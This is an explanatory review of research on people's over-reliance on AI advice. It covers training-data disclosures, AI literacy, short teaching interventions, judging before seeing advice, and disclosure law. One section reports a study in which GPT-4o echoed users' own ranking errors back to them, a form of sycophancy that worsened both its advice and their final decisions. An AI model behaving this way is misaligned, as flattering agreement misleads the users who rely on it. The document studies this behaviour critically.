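These experiments did not test disclosure, but they show that even after a vague warning, people can follow an adviser that has been wrong. In the discussions, all participants had read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. In the second experiment, 89% of those who received no feedback still adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times, compared with 90% for one that had been right.

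In Chen and Sundar's labelling experiment, participants who saw biased errors no longer rated the system as more competent when its training data was well labelled, but good labels still made them more willing to use it. Suresh and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, which tested stated accuracy rather than training data. A higher stated accuracy increased people's trust somewhat, but seeing the system's actual performance could override that effect. None of these studies compared a notice about bad training data with experience of the resulting errors, using the same system and measuring decisions, so they do not establish that people always respond more to what a system does than to what they know about its training.

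Developers could put examples of errors in the disclosure itself. The two photographs of misclassified Black faces were enough to change people's opinions of the system's competence. Users of a loan adviser can't recognise an error by looking, so the developer would have to show the advice next to what the borrower later did. Examples of errors could also put people off the system altogether, as in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues. The examples would work best if they showed both the kinds of cases the system gets wrong and the kinds it gets right.

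### Why didn't the notice about convicts work?

Chen and Sundar's results seem to conflict with those of *Zombies in the Loop?*, where disclosing a much more damaging fact about the training data did not detectably reduce an algorithm's influence. The kind of information may explain part of the difference. A smiling face labelled "sad" shows that the system has learned a wrong answer. Participants who read the notice about convicts had to infer that the algorithm's advice might be bad, and the machine heuristic may discourage that inference.

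The tasks also differed. Participants in the labelling experiment could recognise a happy face without the system's help, while those in the 2022 study faced a dilemma with no agreed answer. Jones and colleagues found that people were easier to persuade when they were less confident in their own answer, so an algorithm may keep more of its influence over a difficult moral choice even after a damaging disclosure.

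The most important difference is probably what the researchers measured. Chen and Sundar asked people how they felt about the system, while Krügel and colleagues measured how far the advice moved people's judgments. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong as more often incorrect than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both about equally. Participants in the 2022 study might likewise have said they distrusted the convict-trained algorithm if asked, and still have followed it.

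Chen and Sundar also asked participants to rate the training data just before rating their trust in the system. Those questions may have prompted people to connect the two, which users of a real system would have to do on their own. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a disclosure would affect trust in ordinary use.

The experiments also compared different things. Chen and Sundar compared favorable information about training data with unfavorable information, and people trusted the system more when the information was favorable. Suresh et al. and Correll et al. compared more information with less, and people given more information followed the system more. If both effects are real, a notice about a flaw could lower trust by revealing the flaw but also raise it by making the system seem well documented. If the flaw is minor, the notice might raise trust overall.

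The 2022 results are compatible with this. The convict-trained algorithm had 6.5 points more influence than the opaque one, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 16 points. The difference could also arise because people have reason to distrust an algorithm when they don't know the basis of its advice. The experiments by Krügel, Suresh, Correll and their colleagues all measured decisions or judgments about specific cases, and none found that information about training data helped people resist bad advice.

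## Do people with more digital or AI literacy rely on AI advice less blindly?

People with more digital or AI literacy don't consistently rely on AI advice less blindly. People who know more about AI are often less eager to use it, but that doesn't show they are better at rejecting bad advice. The few studies that measured what people did with advice found no simple tendency for more knowledgeable people to rely on it less, and none of these studies gave people a notice about training data.

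### What would a user need to know?

Krügel and colleagues recommended digital literacy. AI literacy, which is narrower, means understanding how AI systems learn, where they fail and how to judge their output. Statistical skill and knowledge of the task could also help someone use a disclosure. The table applies all four kinds of skill and knowledge to the loan officer whose system had few self-employed borrowers in its training data.

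| Kind of knowledge | What it would help the loan officer do |
|---|---|
| Digital literacy | Find the notice and judge whether its source is credible |
| AI literacy | Realise that the system may do worse on kinds of borrower that are rare in its data |
| Statistical skill | See that a high average accuracy can hide a low accuracy for a small group |
| Knowledge of lending | Judge how far self-employed borrowers differ from salaried ones, and how well she assesses them herself |

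AI literacy is the hardest of the four to do without, because it includes knowing that a system reproduces patterns in its examples. Knowing this and having a low opinion of convicts' moral judgment would have been enough to see the notice about convicts as a warning. People can use phones and search engines well without knowing it, so general digital literacy is probably the least useful of the four. Knowledge of the task can sometimes replace the others, since an experienced lender may recognise a bad recommendation without any notice.

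### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Researchers measure literacy either by asking people how competent they are or by testing them. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of 47 Swedish breast radiologists, used self-ratings, and 66% rated their competence to evaluate whether an AI system's assessment was correct as "high" or "somewhat high". *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used tests, with multiple-choice questions such as "What is training data and why is it important?" The right answer is that developers use it to calibrate a model while creating it. The wrong answers include that it is used to test the finished model and that it is used to teach new users how to work with the model.

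Self-ratings depend heavily on the question. Only 26% of the same radiologists rated their AI literacy as high or somewhat high. The two answers may not conflict, because a radiologist can check an AI system's reading against her own reading of the image, which requires knowledge of mammograms rather than AI. But a researcher who asked only one of these questions would have counted either two-thirds or a quarter of the group as competent, depending on the question.

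Self-ratings also measure confidence, which can exceed knowledge. In *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?*, Pearson reports on a study by Chen and Cui in which people who said they knew more about AI were more sceptical of its use in medicine. Chen and Cui suspect that some of these people overestimated their own understanding and underestimated the technology. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, a survey in Istanbul, makes the general point that self-ratings measure what people think they can do, while test-like questions come closer to measuring what they actually do.

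Someone could do well on Tully and colleagues' longer test without knowing what training data is, which matters most for a training-data disclosure. Only one of the test's 25 questions is about this. Others cover a security standard for card payments, American health privacy law and where to store passwords. Pure guessing would give an average of 7.5 right answers, and the median in a representative American sample was 13.

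### Who wants to use AI, and who trusts it?

Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy scores were generally more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it or have it used. Most people expect the opposite. For example, all 36 insurance executives in the team's survey said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The table shows the correlations between AI literacy and receptivity in five of the studies, calculated from the published test statistics.

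| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

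These relationships are small to moderate. Literacy accounts for about 10% of the differences between people in the strongest and half a percent in the weakest.

The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. People with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this partly accounted for their greater receptivity. Wanting to use AI is evidently different from believing in its competence, since people with lower scores in the study of general readiness rated AI as less capable and feared it more.

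The relationship also depends on the task. In another study of 1,006 people, those with lower scores were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. People with higher scores were keener on it for tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts. If this pattern extends to advice, less literate people might be more open to a machine's moral advice, and more literate people to its forecasts about loans.

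Careless answering might explain some of these results. People who click at random will do badly on the literacy test and, on average, land in the middle of a preference scale. If most careful participants prefer a person to AI, those random answers will look like enthusiasm for AI. Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive participants in most of the studies, though in one the check was to subtract four from 12. But careless people should also have done badly on the general-knowledge quiz given to the 401 online workers, and controlling for that quiz and other differences between people did not weaken the link between literacy and use. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results.

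Even if the link is real, it is weak evidence about over-reliance. Undergraduates who said they would have a chatbot complete an assignment but would check its facts counted as highly receptive. Only the top answer on the scale, submitting the chatbot's work as written, resembles blind reliance. A person who never chooses to use AI may still defer to it when an employer shows them its recommendation.

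Studies of trust in medical AI have produced mixed results. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe a 2025 study by Yao, Zhou and colleagues in which people with more digital literacy trusted medical AI more, while people with more AI literacy trusted it less. This cross-sectional study compared people at one point in time, so it can't establish that either kind of literacy caused the difference. Haritz and colleagues don't give the size of either relationship.

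If the finding holds, it counts against the advice to improve digital literacy. People who are comfortable with technology may expect it to work well because it has before. If so, teaching people general digital skills could make them trust a badly trained system more. The lower trust associated with AI literacy isn't necessarily an improvement either, because some medical AI is trustworthy.

Other surveys found different patterns:

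- In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 77% of the 211 patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients.
- In *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,039 US adults, neither AI knowledge nor health literacy was associated with trust in health systems' use of AI.

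The surveys asked about different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Someone can think AI will improve medicine and still doubt that the local hospital will use it responsibly. Self-described experts may also be enthusiasts who overestimate their knowledge. But none of the surveys recorded whether patients followed a wrong recommendation, so they can't show whether literacy protects people from bad advice.

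### Who follows the advice?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured behaviour in a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

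The researchers predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about the right amount. This pattern is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The researchers measured each person's background in AI with an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as having read about AI, made up two-fifths of the index, experience coding or using AI applications another two-fifths, and two quiz questions the last fifth. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often people would change their answer after an algorithm's advice.

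| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, but the low figure for the highest level is doubtful. The published coefficients give 16% for a perfect score on the whole index, and nobody scored above 0.86. At that score they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The quiz result for the highest scorers is also shaky, because only 25 participants got both questions completely right.

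It is also unclear at what index score reliance starts to fall. In the raw averages, switching peaked near the average score of about 0.22 and then declined. The peak calculated from the coefficients is about 0.42, above the scores of at least three-quarters of participants, which would mean that more background went with more reliance for most people.

A bigger problem is that the main measure counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. If novices and experts both switch about a fifth of the time, novices might be ignoring good advice while experts reject bad advice, as Horowitz and Kahn propose, but the rates could also match if neither group could tell good advice from bad. Switching was also often reasonable, since participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, and so most had little reason to prefer their own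 judgment.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm and had better calibrated trust. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers think this probably helped, though they can't prove it.

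The cadets differed from the public in other ways that could matter. They had chosen and trained for military careers, so they might take more care when identifying an enemy aircraft. They were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and earned a little course credit. They took part in May 2025, while the public had taken part by mid-2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

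### Does expertise in the task help?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, reported over-reliance and under-reliance separately, which makes their results easier to interpret. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They defined effective praise as praise that connects a specific achievement to effort. GPT-4 gave advice on most of the questions and was right 80% of the time. The table averages results across the four ways the researchers presented this advice.

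| Share of judgments that were wrong | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 70% | 80% |
| AI right, advice hidden | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, advice shown | 18% | 11% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, more than half of participants' answers were wrong even without its advice, so the advice raised the error rate by only 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for non-tutors.

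Tutors resisted wrong advice better, but they also benefited less from right advice. With advice, tutors were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.5% for non-tutors. Both groups would have done better by always following GPT-4. The tutors seem to have discounted its advice in general rather than spotted its errors.

The tutors also had little reason to discount the advice, since they were no more accurate than the non-tutors when working alone (69.6% against 71.4%, not a significant difference). If they resisted it because they felt like experts, as Chen and colleagues suggest, they were overconfident on this task. Tutors who were better at judging praise might have used the advice more selectively. The experiment also tested expertise in tutoring, and the tutors may have known no more about AI than anyone else.

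### Can knowledge or heavy use increase reliance?

The aeroplane results suggest that people with a little background in AI rely on it more than people with none, so over-reliance does not fall with every increase in literacy. Someone who has heard that AI can beat radiologists or chess champions, but not how it fails, has learned mainly reasons to trust it.

Drawing on research on trust, Haritz and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate literacy have the best calibrated trust, and very heavy users may over-rely. Horowitz and Kahn instead found the most reliance among people in the middle. The researchers may be measuring different things, since people can use AI every day without understanding how it learns.

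Heavy use could plausibly increase over-reliance when a system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a hundred good answers is right to think the system is usually accurate, but may stop checking and miss a bad answer. A training-data disclosure would be most useful to this person if it named the cases where the system's past accuracy doesn't predict how well it will do.

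### Could something else explain the correlations?

AI-literate people differ from others in many ways, including education. In a hypothetical example, graduates follow 30% of wrong recommendations and non-graduates follow 50%, and AI literacy has no effect on either group. If 80% of AI-literate people are graduates, compared with 40% of the rest, the AI-literate group will follow 34% of wrong recommendations and the others 42%. A researcher who ignored education would wrongly attribute this eight-point difference to AI literacy.

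Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI in countries with more AI expertise. When they allowed for income, education and life expectancy, the relationship shrank by 40%. It remained statistically significant, but the countries may also differ in ways they didn't measure.

In the tutoring study, the tutors were 22 on average and the non-tutors 39, so the difference attributed to expertise could partly reflect age or how the researchers recruited each group. Apparent age differences can also reflect other factors. In the Istanbul survey, differences between age groups in attitudes to medical AI faded once the researchers accounted for education and health literacy.

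It is hard to tell whether literacy shapes people's attitudes toward AI or the reverse, because people also learn about AI through experience. People who like AI use it more and learn about it as they go, and people who have been misled by a chatbot may become cautious and read about why it happened. The first pattern should make literate people more receptive to AI, the opposite of what Tully and colleagues generally found, but the second could help explain their results.

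Trust in institutions may matter more than any kind of literacy when people judge how an institution uses AI. In the survey of 2,039 US adults, the odds of trusting a health system to use AI responsibly were about four times as high among people who generally trusted the health system more. A hospital's notice about training data might reassure these people because the hospital wrote it, whatever they know about AI.

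### Does literacy change how people respond to a disclosure?

The literacy claim predicts that the same notice will help literate people more. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports a similar test that used reassuring information. Telling people that a health professional would oversee an AI device raised the probability that they trusted it by 19 percentage points among those with little or some familiarity with AI, and by 11 points among those who were very or extremely familiar with it.

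The group less familiar with AI responded more, which doesn't fit the idea that people need literacy before a disclosure can affect them. But people can easily understand oversight without knowing how AI learns, and those who respond readily to reassurance may respond less readily to a warning. Because the experiment measured trust, it also can't show whether the information helped anyone reject bad advice.

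The closest support for the literacy claim comes from the experiment by Suresh and colleagues. A video about a system's output seems to have helped some people who scored high on a maths and logic test but misled those who scored lower. However, the test measured reasoning ability, not AI literacy, and the video didn't describe the training data.

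## Does teaching people about AI reduce over-reliance?

Short lessons about AI have mostly failed to stop people from following its bad advice. One such lesson led students to reject more of ChatGPT's good recommendations but did not noticeably reduce how often they followed its bad ones. Lessons about the specific system people are about to use look more promising, though so far mainly for people who were already good at the task.

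### A remedy for the opposite problem

Krügel and colleagues cite Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, when they recommend digital literacy in *Zombies in the Loop?*. The review covers 61 articles, published between 1950 and 2018, that bear on why people reject algorithms that forecast better than they do. Burton and colleagues sort the proposed causes and solutions into five themes: users' expectations and expertise, how much control they keep over the decision, whether they have an incentive to use the algorithm, whether it suits the way they think, and whether they and the algorithm share an idea of what a good decision is.

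Burton and colleagues discussed literacy as part of expectations and expertise. They proposed training users to work with algorithmic tools, interpret statistical output and appreciate how decision aids can help them, because people who expect an algorithm to be perfect may give up on it after one mistake.

Part of this also applies to over-reliance. Someone who understands that an algorithm errs at a certain rate has a reason not to abandon it after one error and not to follow it every time. But training designed to overcome aversion is considered successful when people use the algorithm more. Teaching people that statistical models usually beat human intuition would be accurate for most forecasting models but harmful if the model had been trained on convicts' judgments. Participants in the 2022 experiments weren't averse to the algorithm. The useful lesson for them would have been that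 the quality of an algorithm's advice depends on the quality of the judgments it imitates.

### What short lessons have achieved

Puppart and Aru (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned high-school students either to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

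Students adopted about 52% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. Those who read it also ignored more of the right recommendations, so the lesson made them worse off.

The students seem to have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes without learning to find them. That kind of distrust is harmful when a system is usually right. If a warning makes someone reject an extra 10 out of every 100 recommendations, chosen at random, from a system that is right 90% of the time, on average nine of those 10 will have been good advice. Half the advice in Puppart and Aru's experiment was wrong, so indiscriminate distrust should have hurt the students' accuracy much less than it would in ordinary use.

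Chiang and Yin (2022) tested more specific lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*. Some participants got no tutorial. The others got a tutorial, interactive or not, on either machine learning in general or the particular model they would use. Participants then made decisions with the model's help, on some cases that resembled its training data and some that didn't. The unfamiliar cases make this experiment especially relevant to disclosure, because a model often fails on the kinds of cases its training data left out.

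The interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were relatively good at the task, in situations where they could outperform the model. No tutorial changed how much the weaker participants relied on it. This makes sense if people need both a reason to doubt a model and a better answer of their own to override it, since the tutorial could only give them a reason to doubt. Weaker participants may even have been right to keep following the model if it was more accurate than they were.

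People's knowledge of their own ability matters as much as their knowledge of AI. In a study of 249 people, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial showing that AI advice could be wrong. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the system too little. The tutorial helped them judge themselves more accurately and rely on the system more appropriately, but it may have harmed people who underestimated themselves. Telling people that AI is fallible could therefore make those with too much or too little confidence in their own judgment rely on it either more or less.

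People can learn when to rely on an algorithm without a lesson on AI. Participants in the *Adapting to the algorithm* experiments received feedback on their own accuracy and information about the algorithm's. Most of those who could request its help then saved their requests for the harder cases and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones. A good disclosure should produce the same selective reliance. But these participants could feel which cases were hard for them, and that feeling can't show a user which cases a flaw in the training data makes hard for the system.

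### Can people learn to get better advice from a chatbot?

A chatbot's advice depends partly on what the user tells it, so training users could improve the advice as well as their response to it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. Each person completed four survival tasks, two before the training and two after. In each task, they ranked items alone by how useful they would be in an emergency, discussed them with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking.

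All 60 participants watched a short video about AI in general and its tendency to agree with users. Of these, 28 also watched a video with five general tips for writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 instead learned to watch for the assistant agreeing with them and for their own biases. Their five strategies included leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking explicitly for criticism and requesting supporting evidence.

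GPT-4o tended to repeat people's errors. Participants' own rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and each additional one was associated with about 0.26 more such items in GPT-4o's recommendations. When GPT-4o repeated a larger share of a person's mistakes, both its advice and the person's final ranking were worse. People who knew least therefore tended to get the worst advice, though some of the shared errors could have arisen because people and chatbots both overrate certain items.

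Training people to resist GPT-4o's repetition of their mistakes had mixed effects. It made GPT-4o much less likely to put a wrong item in the exact position the user had given it (the odds fell by about 74% relative to the other group, with a 95% interval of 27% to 91%). But it didn't detectably reduce the share of users' wrong items that GPT-4o repeated in any position. That estimate is very imprecise, with a range, calculated from the published coefficients, from roughly half the odds to more than double. In both groups, people's final rankings were no more accurate after training than before.

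The apparent improvement in how GPT-4o ordered the wrong items also calls for some caution. Before the training, its ordering matched the user's more closely in the group about to learn the special strategies than in the other group. If the coefficients have their usual meaning, about 70% of the later relative fall in that match only closed the initial gap. Groups that start unusually high often move back towards the average even without training.

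Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that literacy and prompting may not be enough on their own. Both groups in their experiment had some literacy training, so it can't show what training achieves compared with none. It also measured how far GPT-4o copied its users, rather than whether users became better at accepting its right suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones. Still, a user can't leave an error out of the conversation if she doesn't know it is an error. She can only avoid stating her view at all, which is harder over a long discussion.

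### Would a longer course do better?

A page of text or a few minutes of video may be too little to change how people use AI. Haritz and colleagues propose much more ambitious teaching in schools, with an explicit goal of helping pupils match their trust in a system to its abilities. Pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw their rules as a decision tree and then write them as code. They would also collect and prepare data for a model, asking whether the examples are representative, whether the labels are accurate and where bias might come in. Someone who had done this would be more likely to understand why it matters that an algorithm was trained on data about convicts.

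This is a proposal based on existing research, and the reviews that Haritz and colleagues cite suggest that most teaching does not come close to what it describes. In a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, almost 60% of the entries on learning from labelled examples involved the shallowest kinds of contact, such as pressing buttons or running a finished model. Only two had pupils create something of their own in an open-ended way. Another review, of 133 activities, found only about 3% covered the same algorithm from both a technical and a social angle.

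Shallow teaching could even increase over-reliance if it gives pupils moderate familiarity with AI, which was associated with the most switching of answers in Horowitz and Kahn's aeroplane experiment. A convincing trial would randomly assign classes to a course and test how pupils use right and wrong advice months later, when they are no longer thinking about the lessons.

### Why some lessons work better than others

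The more successful lessons gave people information they could apply to a particular decision. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise link over-reliance to limited education about where systems are error-prone or overconfident. Users who learn that a model does badly on a certain kind of case know when to stop and think, which they can't learn from a general warning.

Lessons about a specific system's faults go out of date. A user who has learned where one chatbot fails may have to learn again when the developer replaces it, and might meanwhile distrust the new one on questions it answers well. Schools can't teach the particular faults of systems that don't yet exist, but they can teach the general principle that a system reproduces patterns in the examples it was trained on. Each system's training-data disclosure can then supply the specifics. This is the best argument for combining literacy with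 disclosure, and it is stronger than the argument for either alone.

Teaching people about AI also won't reduce over-reliance if they don't use what they learn. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people with limited time and attention may accept a system's output without checking it when a task is too demanding. For example, a recruiter who understands training data can still approve an algorithm's shortlist unchecked at the end of a long day. People who want to escape a painful moral choice also have a reason not to use what they know. This may be why Krügel and colleagues later called for ethical literacy too, in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*.

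### The experiment that would test the literacy claim

None of these teaching experiments also varied what people were told about a system's training data, and the claim that users need literacy to benefit from disclosure appears to be untested. *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) is a related study of forecasting, but it examined disclosure of how an algorithm works rather than what it was trained on, and analytic thinking style rather than knowledge of AI.

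A direct test would randomly assign people to one of four groups. Half would take a lesson on how algorithms learn from examples, while the rest took an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Within each half, some people would then read that the algorithm imitated convicted criminals and others would read nothing about its training data. Everyone would receive the algorithm's advice, for or against favouring the friend, and the researchers would calculate its influence in each group. The literacy claim predicts an interaction, meaning that the effect of the notice depends on the lesson:

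interaction = reduction in influence from the notice with the lesson − reduction in influence from the notice without it

The invented results below show why researchers would need all four groups. Each number is the advice's influence, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What happens | No lesson, no notice | No lesson, notice | Lesson, no notice | Lesson, notice | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
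| The lesson makes the notice useful | 13 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| The lesson makes people distrust all algorithms | 13 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The notice works without the lesson | 13 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 |

Only the top row supports the claim. If the researchers had given everyone the notice and varied only the lesson, the top two rows would both have looked like successes, with influence falling from 13 points to 3 or 5. But in the middle row, the lesson would have reduced the influence of a well-trained algorithm just as much.

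The experiment would need roughly 4,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points, and about 19,000 for one of five points, if answers varied as much as they did in the 2022 experiments. Asking each person about several dilemmas would reduce these numbers. So would measuring how far people moved from a judgment they made before the advice, although asking for that first judgment could change how they respond.

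A moral dilemma can show whether the lesson and notice reduce the algorithm's influence, but not whether they improve decisions. To test that, researchers could repeat the experiment with the loan adviser, whose training data included few self-employed borrowers. The notice would state this, and the lesson would explain why it matters. If the combination worked as intended, people would follow wrong advice about self-employed applicants less often and still follow right advice about salaried applicants just as often.

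### Does judging first work better than teaching?

Users can also commit to a judgment before they see the advice, which takes no knowledge of AI. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe this as a form of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept a system's answer. For example, a recruiter would have to choose a candidate before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, and could then change her mind.

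In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested asking people to decide before seeing AI advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply displaying the advice and an explanation. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to leave them out.

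People can still over-rely on advice when they make their own judgment before seeing it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, up to 67% of students abandoned a right answer they had already given. They might have done even worse if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment had no group that did.

Forming a judgment before consulting a chatbot can also backfire. In the study by Koyuturk and colleagues, all participants first ranked the items alone, and the assistant then repeated many of their mistakes. A user who tells the chatbot what she has decided may get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation. She would do better to write her answer down and ask the question without revealing it. An employer could have its software record the user's judgment without passing it to the model.

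For moral advice, a written judgment would also show people that their view had changed, which most of those who followed ChatGPT in the trolley experiment seem not to have noticed. But people who noticed the change might not reverse it.

Another option is to show the evidence behind the advice on the same screen. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to consider eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict and two documents they could open. Participants overwhelmingly called the documents the most useful information they had, whether the verdict was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the system also gave an explanation in words. Making evidence easy to open seems to matter, because people followed links to sources only 22–28% of the time in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite.

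In a pilot with no time limit, some people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then limited people to five minutes per claim and changed the task from judging the claim to deciding whether to use the system's prediction. Some over-reliance may therefore disappear if people have time to do the work themselves. But this remedy suits factual questions much better than moral ones, because participants in the 2022 experiments could not have learned from a document whether to favour their friend.

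### Whose job is it to prevent over-reliance?

Teaching users to spot bad advice leaves much of the work to the people least able to do it. A developer can examine the training data, test the system on each group of users and fix a fault once for everyone, while a user sees one recommendation at a time and may never learn how it turned out. Even an excellent course would miss people who never took it, forgot it or found it too difficult, and they deserve the same protection as everyone else.

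A German court took a similar view in a 2026 case about Google's AI-generated search summaries. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Google argued that users knew not to trust such information blindly. The court rejected this defence and held the company liable, noting that nothing had warned readers that the content might be unreliable. That reasoning could lead companies to add a warning to shift responsibility to readers, but experiments suggest that many people would still follow bad answers.

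Krügel and colleagues argue in *Zombies in the Loop?* that people cannot count on regulation alone to make AI advisers trustworthy and should not have to wait until they discover the errors themselves. This is a good practical point, because no regulator could check every adviser, and a chatbot that passes inspection will still answer questions no inspector thought to ask.

But this shows only that users need some protection when regulation fails, not which kind. There are also options besides regulating developers and educating users. An employer can require recruiters to judge candidates before they see the algorithm's advice, give them enough time to do so, and check how often they override the advice correctly. These measures put most of the work on the organisation that chose the algorithm, and they can help recruiters who don't know what training data is.

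## What must developers disclose about training data, and could a user act on it?

Developers must disclose a good deal about training data, but little of it reaches the people deciding whether to follow algorithmic advice. Regulators and organisations that use AI systems are due to get the most detail, while the public gets summaries meant largely for copyright holders. A US rule that gave doctors access to descriptions of training data ends on 28 December 2026. Someone who read a public summary would learn almost nothing about whether a particular answer was good. The better argument for disclosure is that experts can use it to protect people who can't use it themselves.

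### Formats written for developers

The best-known format for describing training data is the datasheet, a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer about it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, grouped the questions by stage, from why the creators made the dataset to how they collected, labelled and maintain it. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data so that they can spot problems early, which means a datasheet can improve a system even if no user reads it.

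Model cards describe a trained model rather than a dataset. Mitchell and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers report a model's results for different groups of people as well as its overall accuracy. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the card's nine sections, only one of which covers training data.

Two other formats cover the people behind the data in more detail. In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe both the people who produced the language and the people who labelled it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on crowdsourced labelling, where the labellers' backgrounds can affect the labels they choose.

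The convict-trained algorithm in *Zombies in the Loop?* shows how much the choice of format matters.

| Format | Where a reader might learn about the convicts |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Answers about who supplied and labelled the data |
| Data statement | Description of the people who wrote or labelled the text |
| Model card | Training data section, if the developer thought to mention them |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Description of the labellers |

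Even a good format is less useful if dataset creators leave parts of it incomplete. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the sections on a dataset's uses and purpose were the most complete, and those on collection and processing the least. An engineer choosing a dataset may care most about what it is for, but the convicts would be mentioned under collection or processing.

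Few of these documents are written for people who take algorithmic advice. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes datasheets as mainly for the people who create and use datasets, though policymakers and consumer advocates can also benefit. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators more than they serve the people affected by a model's outputs.

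### Who gets the information under the law?

Five legal duties cover training data directly. The table shows where they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Duty | What developers must describe | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Content used to train a general-purpose model | The public | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Relevant facts about a high-risk system's data, "when appropriate" | The organisation using the system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
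| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Origin, selection and labelling of a high-risk system's data | Regulators and approved assessors | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's AB 2013 | Datasets behind a generative AI system | The public | In force, with a court challenge under way |
| US health-IT rule (HTI-1) | Data behind clinical prediction tools | Clinicians and other users of the software | Ends on 28 December 2026 |

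Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The loan adviser from the earlier example would be one. Under Article 13, its developer would have to give the bank instructions that include, when appropriate, relevant information about the training data and the system's performance for particular groups.

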